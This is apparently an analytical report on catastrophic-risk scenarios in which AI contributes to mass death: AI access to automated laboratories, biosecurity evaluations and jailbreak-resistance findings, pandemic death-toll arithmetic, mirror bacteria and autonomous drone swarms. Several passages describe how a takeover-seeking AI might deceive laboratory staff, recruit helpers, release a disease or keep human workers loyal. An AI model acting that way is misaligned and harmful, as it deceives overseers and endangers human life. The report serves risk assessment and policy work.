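Laboratory work still depends on tacit knowledge, but skilled staff supply much of it when they set up the laboratory, and later users benefit from it. An AI with access would therefore have practical ability in the kinds of work the staff had planned for. It would have much less ability to do anything new, because somebody would have to adapt the equipment. The staff would also have a chance to notice an odd request, though a busy technician who only refills supplies might miss it.

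AI agents are also weak at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five leading agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents were given the evidence available at the time, but not what the scientists had decided, and were asked for the next step. Graders checked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual choice. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria and the weakest met 18.4%.

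The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, but they rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This resembles the gap between knowledge and judgement in human beginners. The score may understate their ability, since an agent would lose marks for choosing a different but sensible experiment. Each agent tried each task only once, and with 20 tasks the uncertainty is wide, from 34% to 48% for the best agent.

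Developers are working on these weaknesses. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that test whether agents can interpret raw experimental data, which is often ambiguous, unlike the tidy images in scientific papers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 carry out a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms as part of its safety testing. A simulation is a reasonable test of planning, but it leaves out much of the work that AutoDNA's staff still do by hand.

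The published work describes laboratories in late 2026 that can do parts of biological research under AI direction, with people involved before, during and after the experiment. An AI that wanted to work secretly would have to deceive those people, hire others or find some who shared its aims. A human group with its own automated laboratory would not have that problem, but it would need the money and skill to build the laboratory.

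Wider access could also cause unintended harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI is likely to increase both the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. Accidents probably add most to the risk of billions of deaths when they happen to someone already working on something exceptionally dangerous.

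### How developers rate their own models

AI companies were already treating biology as a serious risk before the laboratory trial reported its results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates models by the severe harm they could enable. It promises not to release a model rated "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

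In July 2025 OpenAI treated a new agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, have the same rating (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026)).

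These ratings are useful because they trigger safeguards, but they are an imprecise measure of danger. Models improved a great deal in the 16 months between the two releases, yet the rating stayed the same, because High covers everything from a possible small benefit to novices up to the next threshold. A company's commercial interest would normally favour a low rating for its own products, so a High rating is more believable than a low one would be.

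SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, describes mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, rather than a distinct step up. It also includes one of the clearer public examples of a safeguard that failed and was then repaired.

### How well the safeguards work

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that scan conversations and block harmful answers. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with different combinations of these protections. With the separate filters turned off, an early version rarely refused a set of requests it should have refused. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused all of them. Versions with the full protections always refused them.

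This is encouraging because the outer layer worked while the inner one was faulty, and because outside testers found the fault before release. But they had little time. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public launch. Refusing every request in one test set also doesn't show how a model will respond to a patient person who tries other approaches.

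AISI's experts have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, but the effort required has risen sharply for some of them. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to forbidden biology questions from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

Protection also varies widely between models. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on the developer's effort. Models that anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because the developer no longer controls them. In late 2025, these models were about four to eight months behind the best private ones. On those figures, strong safeguards on the leading models delay wide access to a dangerous ability by months but don't prevent it. AISI thinks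 the delay is still valuable if governments and scientists use it to prepare.

Other protections apply when someone tries to obtain materials or services. Many DNA synthesis companies screen orders and check who their customers are. Some AI developers also base what people can use partly on who they are. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, lists this "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on checks outside the model, such as a supplier's, than on the model's refusals.

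There is much less public evidence on how many dangerous attempts these outside checks would stop. Their main attraction is that they work whichever AI model a person has used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous attempts and that checks on orders and customers stop 80% of the rest. Then 2% would get through:

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The two layers may not be independent. If the people who get past the first are unusually capable, the second might stop only half of them, and 5% would get through. With a downloadable model that has no safeguards, only the outside checks would remain, and 20% or more would get through. Those who got through could still fail, as the trial's participants found even with a complete laboratory.

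A scenario that gives an AI laboratory access assumes that some of these protections are gone. Refusals are meant to stop harmful users, and they do little against a model that is itself pursuing a harmful aim or an operator who has trained it not to refuse. Checks by suppliers and human staff would still apply. This is a good reason to leave decisions about orders and experiments to people who do not rely on the AI's account of what it is doing.

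Governments have begun to pay for defences that do not depend on stopping every attempt. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million of government money and company commitments, which will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The improvements in biology that worry Amodei could also help the lab's scientists, who have the advantage of working openly in good laboratories with colleagues they can ask.

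## Whether an epidemic could kill most people

No known epidemic has come close to killing half of humanity, although a few have killed half or more of the people in one region. To kill most people, anyone who got past the obstacles in the laboratory would still have to cause an epidemic that killed a far larger share of humanity than any known one has.

### What past epidemics did

Between 1347 and 1351 the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and some historians put Europe's losses higher. Historians estimate the deaths from tax rolls, church records and burials, which survive only for some places. Records from Asia and Africa are thinner, so nobody knows the worldwide toll. If Europe had about 80 million of the world's 400 million people, losing a quarter to a half of them would have meant the death of 5–10% of humanity in Europe alone.

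The worst regional losses followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Estimates of the population there in 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million. A common middle estimate is 60 million, falling by about 90% by 1600. That loss would equal roughly a tenth of the world's population at the time. But no single disease caused it, and it took a century of repeated epidemics, along with war, forced labour and hunger.

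Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17 million to 100 million, in a world of 1.8 billion people. The range is wide partly because many countries kept poor records. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19. Statisticians who compare total deaths with the number expected in normal years estimate roughly 15 to 30 million.

| Epidemic | Share of humanity killed | The same share of people today |
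|---|---|---|
| Black Death (Europe only) | 5–10% | 410–820 million |
| Epidemics and conquest in the Americas, 1492–1600 | about 10% | about 820 million |
| 1918 influenza | 1–6% | 80–460 million |
| COVID-19 | 0.2–0.4% | 16–31 million |

An epidemic that killed half of humanity would kill five times the share of the world's population that died in the Americas over a century, and more than 100 times the share that died of COVID-19.

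Distance explains part of the gap between the regional and global tolls. No ships linked Europe with the Americas or Australia in 1347, so the plague could not reach them. Immunity explains another part. The diseases that Europeans brought across the Atlantic infected people with no previous exposure, while many adults in Europe had already survived them as children.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams, describes a related point from a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk. One team noted that known diseases have now had the chance to spread everywhere, so mass death would require a new one. This rules out a repeat of what happened in the Americas, but there might be no immunity to a new disease on any continent, and aircraft would carry it between continents within days.

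### Infections and deaths

The share of people an epidemic kills is the product of two other shares:

share killed = share infected × share of the infected who die

By one rough estimate, the 1918 influenza infected 500 million people, or 28% of humanity, and killed 50 million of them. It therefore killed 10% of those infected and 2.8% of humanity. COVID-19 infected far more people but killed a much smaller proportion of them. If 80% of humanity caught it and 0.3% of humanity died, it killed about 0.4% of those infected.

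To kill most people, an epidemic would have to infect more than half of them and kill more than half of those it infected. No pandemic in modern times has done both worldwide.

The share infected also depends on what people do. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, R is the number of people each case infects at the start and z is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease:

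z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If R is 2, about 80% of people catch the disease. If people reduce their contacts by 40%, R falls to 1.2 and only about 31% catch it. Even a disease that killed everyone who caught it would then kill less than a third of humanity. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that people keep their contacts down until the epidemic ends, which would be hard for anyone who has to leave home to earn a living.

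Past responses to epidemics have sometimes been very effective. American Samoa closed itself to ships in 1918 and reported no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, cites an estimate that restrictions in the Chinese province of Hubei had cut COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. People would presumably try even harder to avoid a disease that killed most of those it infected. But they can't do so until they know about it, and a government that reacts late has many more infections to deal with.

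Remote communities and people with unusual immunity would probably survive, but they are too few to have much effect on whether most people die.

### Would an engineered disease escape these limits?

Natural diseases evolve to reproduce, not to kill as many people as possible, but a deliberately made disease need not follow that pattern. This is the main reason to think that history understates the danger. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, an essay from the biosecurity team at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, attributes more than 99% of biological extinction risk to technology. It gives roughly the same split, with less confidence, for the risk of a catastrophe with more than 100 million deaths.

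The same author has nevertheless come to think that biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, even in exotic cases. RAND's researchers were more worried and judged a designed disease to be a plausible extinction threat. The Coefficient Giving essay attributes more of the risk to indirect routes, such as an epidemic that leaves too few people to rebuild industry, or an AI that uses disease as part of a takeover.

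The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known high estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over roughly the next century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Thorstad examined Ord's arguments and found little support for either number. Ord shows that laboratories have accidents, that biotechnology is spreading and that some people want to do terrible things. Thorstad accepts most of this, but says none of it establishes that anyone could make a disease capable of ending civilisation.

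Thorstad also thinks Ord presents the history selectively. Ord describes the thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme and its huge stockpiles. But Thorstad quotes a weapons expert, whose judgement Ord leaves out, who said the programme never produced anything able to change the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might build a world-threatening disease as a deterrent, but the strongest states already have nuclear weapons for that. In 2014 the US government commissioned a thousand-page review of the risks of research that alters dangerous viruses. The review modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths, or about 1% of humanity.

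Thorstad wrote in his essay that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. One reader replied that the worry is about much deadlier diseases, so he should instead ask how many of 10,000 different pandemics would kill over half of those infected. The same reader said the Soviet record reflects the science of the 1980s, and that nobody can have evidence yet about the biotechnology of 2085. Another reader objected that Thorstad had based his claim about what "most experts" believe on a handful of groups.

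Another reader partly defended him, arguing that vaccines and protective equipment will improve along with biotechnology, so more powerful tools don't automatically mean more risk. To this reader, Ord's figure still looked ad hoc.

Thorstad seems right that Ord's argument does not justify his estimate of 1 in 30. Thorstad's critics seem right that past failures can't show that the risk from new technology is low. But both sides were arguing about existential catastrophe, not the death of half of humanity. Ord thinks civilisation would probably survive even a global death rate of 25–50%, so his estimate might not include an epidemic that killed four billion people. Someone who agrees with Thorstad about existential catastrophe could consistently give a higher probability to the death of most people.

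### Deaths from failing services

An epidemic also kills people who never catch the disease. If nurses, lorry drivers and power workers are ill or afraid to leave home, patients with other illnesses go untreated and cities run short of food, water and electricity. The total is then:

share killed = D + (1 − D) × S

D is the share of people the disease kills, and S is the share of survivors who then die because services fail. As a hypothetical example, if a disease killed 20% of humanity, 37.5% of the survivors would have to die from failing services for total deaths to reach half of humanity.

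The Black Death did not cause a continent-wide collapse in medieval Europe, which is mildly encouraging. But most medieval families grew their own food, while people in a modern city rely on thousands of strangers coming to work.

Hunger is the easiest of these effects to estimate. If an epidemic cut the food supply by 40%, the loss considered earlier for a breakdown in farm supplies and trade, about 1,370 kilocalories per person per day would remain, against the 1,911 a person needs. If the disease had already killed a fifth of humanity, though, the same food would go further:

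1,370 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1,713 kilocalories per survivor

1,713 ÷ 1,911 ≈ 90%

About 10% of the survivors would then go unfed, and the total death toll would be 28% of humanity. This estimate leaves out deaths from dirty water, untreated illness and violence, and it assumes that the food reaches people. A long power failure during an epidemic could increase those deaths and disrupt food deliveries. Still, the estimate suggests that the toll would reach half of humanity only if the disease itself killed a large share of people or several services failed for months.

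Protecting the workers who run those services could therefore save many other people too. The Coefficient Giving essay argues for stockpiling good respirators and air filters, which would work against diseases nobody had anticipated. Its author thinks that protecting tens of millions of people, including essential workers, might be affordable even for charities. Fifty million people is only 0.6% of humanity, so most of the benefit would have to come from keeping food and power available while everyone else stayed at home.

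### What forecasters expect

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made estimates for epidemics of several sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict important events, ran the tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. The table gives each group's median estimates for events by 2100, as Williams reports them.

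| Outcome | Engineered disease: superforecasters | Engineered disease: biology experts | Natural disease: superforecasters | Natural disease: biology experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| At least 10% dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Nobody asked forecasters about the death of half of humanity, but that outcome lies between the last two rows. A consistent forecaster would therefore put the chance of an engineered disease killing that many between 0.01% and 0.8% if they agreed with the typical superforecaster, and between 1% and 3% if they agreed with the typical expert. The 2021 forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 0.17% for a biological event that killed over 95% of people by 2100.

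There are reasons to be cautious about the experts' estimates. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey behind the last two rows, and FRI had recruited partly from people who already worked on existential risk. Their answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people before 2050, yet gave a 3% chance to an engineered disease killing at least 800 million by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two estimates, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a disease on its own initiative. They may also have thought most of the danger would come after 2050.

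The forecasts for natural disease are well below the historical rate. Teams commonly estimated that diseases killing more than 1% of humanity within five years have historically occurred at a rate of 0.3–0.35% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters lowered this because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance.

FRI's later study dealt directly with AI. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about an epidemic in 2028 that people caused and that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

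| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make a virus in the laboratory | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already did. The experts thought the safeguards in the last row would remove nearly all of the added risk. These safeguards are demanding and include not releasing the most capable models for public download and making the models' protections hard to bypass.

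Later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test, FRI surveyed a different panel for the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than those without. That panel knew how capable the models were, and its median forecast was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues report that the median fell to 0.2% after the panel had seen the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. People were apparently less impressed by success on a written test once it had happened than when it was hypothetical, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the true risk jumped to 1.5% when o3 passed.

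Evidence that AI gives practical help would change the panelists' minds more. Their median estimate rose to 0.7% when they assumed that a future trial found novices five times as likely to succeed with AI. Before the trial's results came out, the median was 0.3%, but the panelists disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes such disagreement to the lack of any real AI-assisted attack to learn from.

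All these AI forecasts concern events far smaller than the death of most people. A toll of 100,000 is about one 41,000th of half of humanity, and COVID-19 killed at least 150 times as many. A separate estimate, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, is similar in scale. Its author calculates that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to mount an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average toll of about 1.4 million:

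12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

The author expects greater damage if AI also contributes to new scientific discoveries.

Getting from these forecasts to half of humanity requires an assumption about how quickly larger epidemics become rarer. Some researchers use a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths reduces the probability by the same factor. For epidemics that have already killed 100,000 people, the chance of passing 4.1 billion is then:

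(100,000 ÷ 4.1 billion)^a

If a is 1, the chance is 1 in 41,000. If a is 0.5, it is about 1 in 200. If the yearly risk of the smaller epidemic is 1.5%, the chance of the larger one over a century is roughly 0.004% in the first case and about 0.7% in the second. No one knows the right value of a for human-caused epidemics, or whether a power law holds for events larger than any on record. The FRI study is useful evidence that AI could make human-caused epidemics several times more likely and that safeguards could prevent most of the increase, but it is almost no evidence about whether such an epidemic would kill billions.

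### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 nearly 40 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. The group included Nobel Prize winners, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but known life overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

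The scientists fear that the natural defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the bacteria might spread through the environment and cause permanent harm. Avoiding infected people might then not keep someone safe, so some of the limits on ordinary epidemics might not apply. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some of them had worked towards creating the bacteria before they changed their minds, and that by early 2026 they believed no one was still trying.

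Several American funders have since said they will not pay for such work. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but Ireland found no sign of one in February 2026. In an article for Think Global Health, some of the scientists argue that self-restraint is not enough and that governments need lasting policies.

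Other scientists doubt parts of the warning. Zhu (2025), a biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, argues in *Nature* that making a whole mirror organism is far beyond present science and that restricting basic research would be premature. He notes that the field has useful products, such as drugs that last longer in the body, and that a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror molecules alone. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* describes new modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror ones in the wild. Early simulations support one part of the warning, suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work. It is less clear whether the immune system would detect the bacteria, and researchers have proposed ways to study this without making one.

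The main policy disagreement is about timing. Zhu wants rules that tighten as the science advances, and thinks there would still be enough time to act after an earlier milestone in research on ordinary cells. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) see few reliable warning signs and fear that once the first experiment succeeds, it might already be too late to contain the organism. They want the United States to renounce mirror life publicly, regardless of what it suspects others are doing, and to work with China on shared restraint. Their caution seems justified while the worst case remains possible, because a ban on creating the organism would sacrifice little and need not stop work on drugs.

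Mirror life might be possible in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026). An AI no more capable than today's skilled scientists would face the same unsolved problems they do, so giving it a laboratory now would not enable it to make mirror bacteria. However, large numbers of such AIs could speed up the research.

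## Whether automated weapons could kill on that scale, and what AI needs people for

An autonomous weapon kills only the people it reaches, whereas a disease spreads by itself and smoke from a nuclear war can ruin harvests in countries that nobody attacked. To kill billions with autonomous weapons, somebody would have to build and launch enormous numbers of them. The people who worry most about these weapons think AI removes one of the main obstacles to doing so.

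### Russell's argument about numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has campaigned for years to ban autonomous weapons. He argues that one person could use large numbers of them because they need no supervision after launch. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he said "you can launch as many as you want". A rifle, by contrast, needs somebody to aim it, so an army that wants to fire ten times as many rifles needs ten times as many soldiers. Russell (2022) expects autonomous weapons to become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

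"Selective" means a swarm could kill the members of one ethnic or religious group and spare other people and buildings. "Scalable" means more weapons produce proportionately more deaths. Russell points out that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing any obvious line. The first use of a nuclear weapon would be such a line, and other governments would notice it at once.

Sceptics have been wrong about how soon the technology would arrive. Around 2015, arms control groups thought autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. In 2017 the Russian ambassador told Russell that weapons like those he described could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A United Nations report later suggested that Turkish-made drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without human control.

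However, a few autonomous weapons do not amount to a weapon of mass destruction. Russell told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that the barrier was mass production. Even people who warn about swarms predict far fewer than billions of deaths. According to a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, swarms will be able to cause tens of thousands of casualties and "eventually, millions". If they killed ten million people, the toll would still have to be about 410 times higher to reach half of humanity.

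### Defences, cost and the view of risk researchers

In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which small armed drones carry out massacres. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, replied in an article. His research centre, CNAS, introduces the article on its website in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which calls the film "very much science fiction".

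Scharre argued that every military technology has a countermeasure. The US government was already working on ways to jam, hack and shoot down small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell and three colleagues replied that autonomous weapons could still plausibly cause mass destruction. Both positions can be partly right, because defences that protect an army or a rich capital may never reach a poor village. But any defence increases the number of weapons the attacker needs, by a factor of ten if it stops nine in ten.

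After a group outside government attacked with 13 homemade drones at once, Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, expected such groups to launch larger attacks with more autonomous drones. He did not think they would acquire enough drones to cause mass destruction. This prediction does not cover what a state could do.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, considered states as well. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years. They concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause even a catastrophe of that size in the near future. Killing half of humanity would mean more than 4,000 times as many deaths as their threshold.

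One of their reasons was that states already own more destructive weapons. Swarms might also cost more than nuclear weapons for the same harm, though not dramatically more. Their other main reason was limited production, and they cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. They acknowledged that a government preparing for war with a major power could expand production quickly.

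### How many weapons it would take

Production has since grown far beyond that forecast. In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. At 10 million a year, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in less than two hours, although most are much smaller and cheaper than the aircraft in the forecast. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives a consistent figure for 2026 of about 8 to 9 million first-person-view drones, which are small drones that a pilot steers through a camera.

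Ukraine says it could increase production to more than 30 million drones a year with enough money from its allies, according to Udinmwen's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026). It makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or roughly 1% of its current drone production, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

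The table shows how long it would take at each rate to make one drone for every person in half of humanity.

| Ukrainian production | Drones a year | Years to make 4.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones, August 2026 | 110,000 | about 37,000 |
| Long-range drones, planned | 365,000 | about 11,000 |
| All drones, July 2026 | 10 million | 410 |
| All drones, target | 20 million | 205 |
| All drones, with allied funding | 30 million | 137 |

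Even these figures overstate what the weapons could do, because they assume that every drone kills somebody. The war in Ukraine has killed far fewer people since 2022 than the number of drones Ukraine now makes in a year. Many drones only carry cameras or supplies, and many others miss, break down or lose their signal. Most drones also can't fly far beyond the front line, whereas half of humanity is spread over every inhabited continent.

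Growth could in principle close the gap. Zelensky says people doubted him when he first promised a million drones a year. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency have risen almost 3.7 times in a year. If total production multiplied by 3.7 every year, it would pass 4.1 billion a year within five years:

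10 million × 3.7⁵ ≈ 6.9 billion

Nobody plans anything like this, and the procurement agency's deliveries may have grown faster than total production. Still, the world's factories make more than a billion smartphones a year, so making billions of small machines is physically possible. Hiding them would be harder. A government or an AI would need to take over much of the world's electronics industry for years, in full view of everyone else. Russell himself assumes, in arguing for a treaty, that inspectors could detect secret mass production. If he is right, an attack on billions of people could hardly come as a surprise.

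### Autonomy in recent wars

Ukraine has many drones, but most lack the autonomy that Russell's argument requires. Scharre told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the drones there were mostly remotely controlled and did not really work together. If each drone needs a pilot while it flies, one person cannot direct thousands at once. Scharre expects swarms that coordinate their own movements, but probably over the next several decades.

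By late 2026 autonomy had spread only a little further. Activists say that armed drones have chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few conflicts, but that no army has introduced them widely (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Maas and colleagues note that some drones in Ukraine could operate autonomously, but that it is hard to establish whether anyone has used them that way. From the ground, a drone that chose its own target may look the same as one with a pilot.

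Scharre worries more about speed than about the number of people a swarm could kill. In financial markets, trading programs sometimes react to each other so fast that prices collapse before anyone can step in. He fears a "flash war", in which opposing weapons escalate a fight in the same way. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but he sees no equivalent way to pause a war.

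A flash war fought only with drones would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear war, so it would be most dangerous if it drew in nuclear powers. Maas and colleagues judge the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting them.

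Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can block them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. Russell blamed the same two countries for the deadlock four years earlier.

Russell has described a compromise that might suit the major powers better than a complete ban. A treaty could set a minimum size for autonomous weapons, which would rule out the small, cheap ones that someone could launch in huge numbers. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Governments set a precedent in 1868 when they banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams, a limit that countries still roughly observe. Russell would prefer a complete ban, because he expects manufacturers to push against any size limit and thinks a partial ban would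 mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

The compromise would reduce the danger to most of humanity nearly as much as a complete ban would, because that danger depends on how many weapons there are. It would do less to prevent a flash war, because large autonomous weapons could also start one.

### Mass killing with simple weapons

Counting weapons may be the wrong way to judge the danger, because people have committed some of the worst mass killings with very simple ones. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered 850,000 people in three months, mainly with machetes and garden tools. An article on the news site Portside uses this example to play down autonomous weapons, arguing that selective killing machines would be hugely costly to develop for mass use. But the example can also support the more alarming conclusion that, if mass killing depends mainly on control of a society, an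 AI with that control would not need billions of drones.

Even regimes with great control have killed less than half of the people they ruled. In the Rwandan genocide, the killers murdered roughly 12% of a population of about 7 million. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge controlled nearly every part of daily life from 1975 to 1979, and about a fifth to a quarter of the population died, many from hunger, disease and overwork. Those shares of today's world population would be about 1 billion and 2 billion people.

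The shares are much higher among the groups that killers singled out. The Nazis and their helpers murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, and most of Rwanda's Tutsi died in the genocide. In both cases most other people took part, looked away or were too frightened to help. A campaign against most of humanity could not rely on such a majority, because most people would be its targets.

These killings needed a great deal of human help. The Rwandan organisers had a government whose orders reached individual villages, officials who passed them on, and radio stations that told listeners their neighbours were enemies. They also needed people to do the killing. One scholarly estimate puts the number of killers at about 200,000, or roughly one for every four victims. At that ratio, killing half of humanity would take about a billion killers:

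4.1 billion ÷ (850,000 ÷ 200,000) ≈ 965 million

Regimes that killed through hunger and forced labour needed fewer killers per victim, but they still depended on guards, police and clerks. Most of these workers expected to survive, and many expected to gain. An AI could try to keep its human helpers loyal by turning one group against another, as RAND's critics suggested. That would become harder with each round of killing, as the remaining helpers began to wonder whether they were next.

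Machines could remove the need for some of these people. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre says that one of the last checks on a dictator is that security forces may refuse an order to fire on their own citizens. Forces in parts of Eastern Europe refused at the end of the Cold War, though Chinese troops obeyed at Tiananmen Square. Autonomous weapons could remove this unreliable check.

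A ruler who could kill without soldiers' consent might kill far more people than one who needed it. This seems the most serious danger from autonomous weapons themselves, and it doesn't require superintelligence. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and mass repression as cases where their reassuring conclusion might not hold, and say researchers have studied them too little.

Even if automated weapons replaced soldiers, people would still have to make, repair and move the weapons, and those workers could go on strike or sabotage them. They might be less likely to refuse than a soldier facing a crowd, because their work is several steps removed from the killing. A human ruler also needs subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight wars, which is a strong reason not to kill most of the population, however many automated weapons are available.

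### What an AI would lose

An AI acting for its own ends would need people too. It would run on chips in data centres, which need electricity from power stations that people operate. Technicians replace failed parts. New chips come from factories that depend on specialised machines, chemicals and components from several continents, and drivers and sailors transport them.

Some of these needs are more urgent than others. Without staff, many power grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Chips would last longer. If 5% of them failed each year, an invented figure, and nobody replaced any, half would still work after about 13 years:

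0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

An AI that killed everyone would therefore probably lose most of its electricity long before it ran short of working chips. Some forum contributors reply that a small system could keep running on solar panels, which last 25 to 30 years. They accept that making new chips would be much harder.

If an AI killed half of humanity, about 4.1 billion people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1975. That could be more than enough to run the power stations and chip factories. Dependence on human labour is therefore a better reason to expect an AI to avoid wiping out humanity than to expect it to avoid killing half of it.

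The cause of the deaths would matter as much as their number. In the largest war modelled in the famine study by Xia and colleagues, the seven countries attacked have most of the world's data centres. Even an AI that survived the explosions would depend on starving people to restore its power and supplies. A severe epidemic would leave the buildings intact but keep many workers away. An AI about as capable as a skilled person would find it very hard to predict which essential workers would survive and whether they would return to work.

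### A robotic economy first

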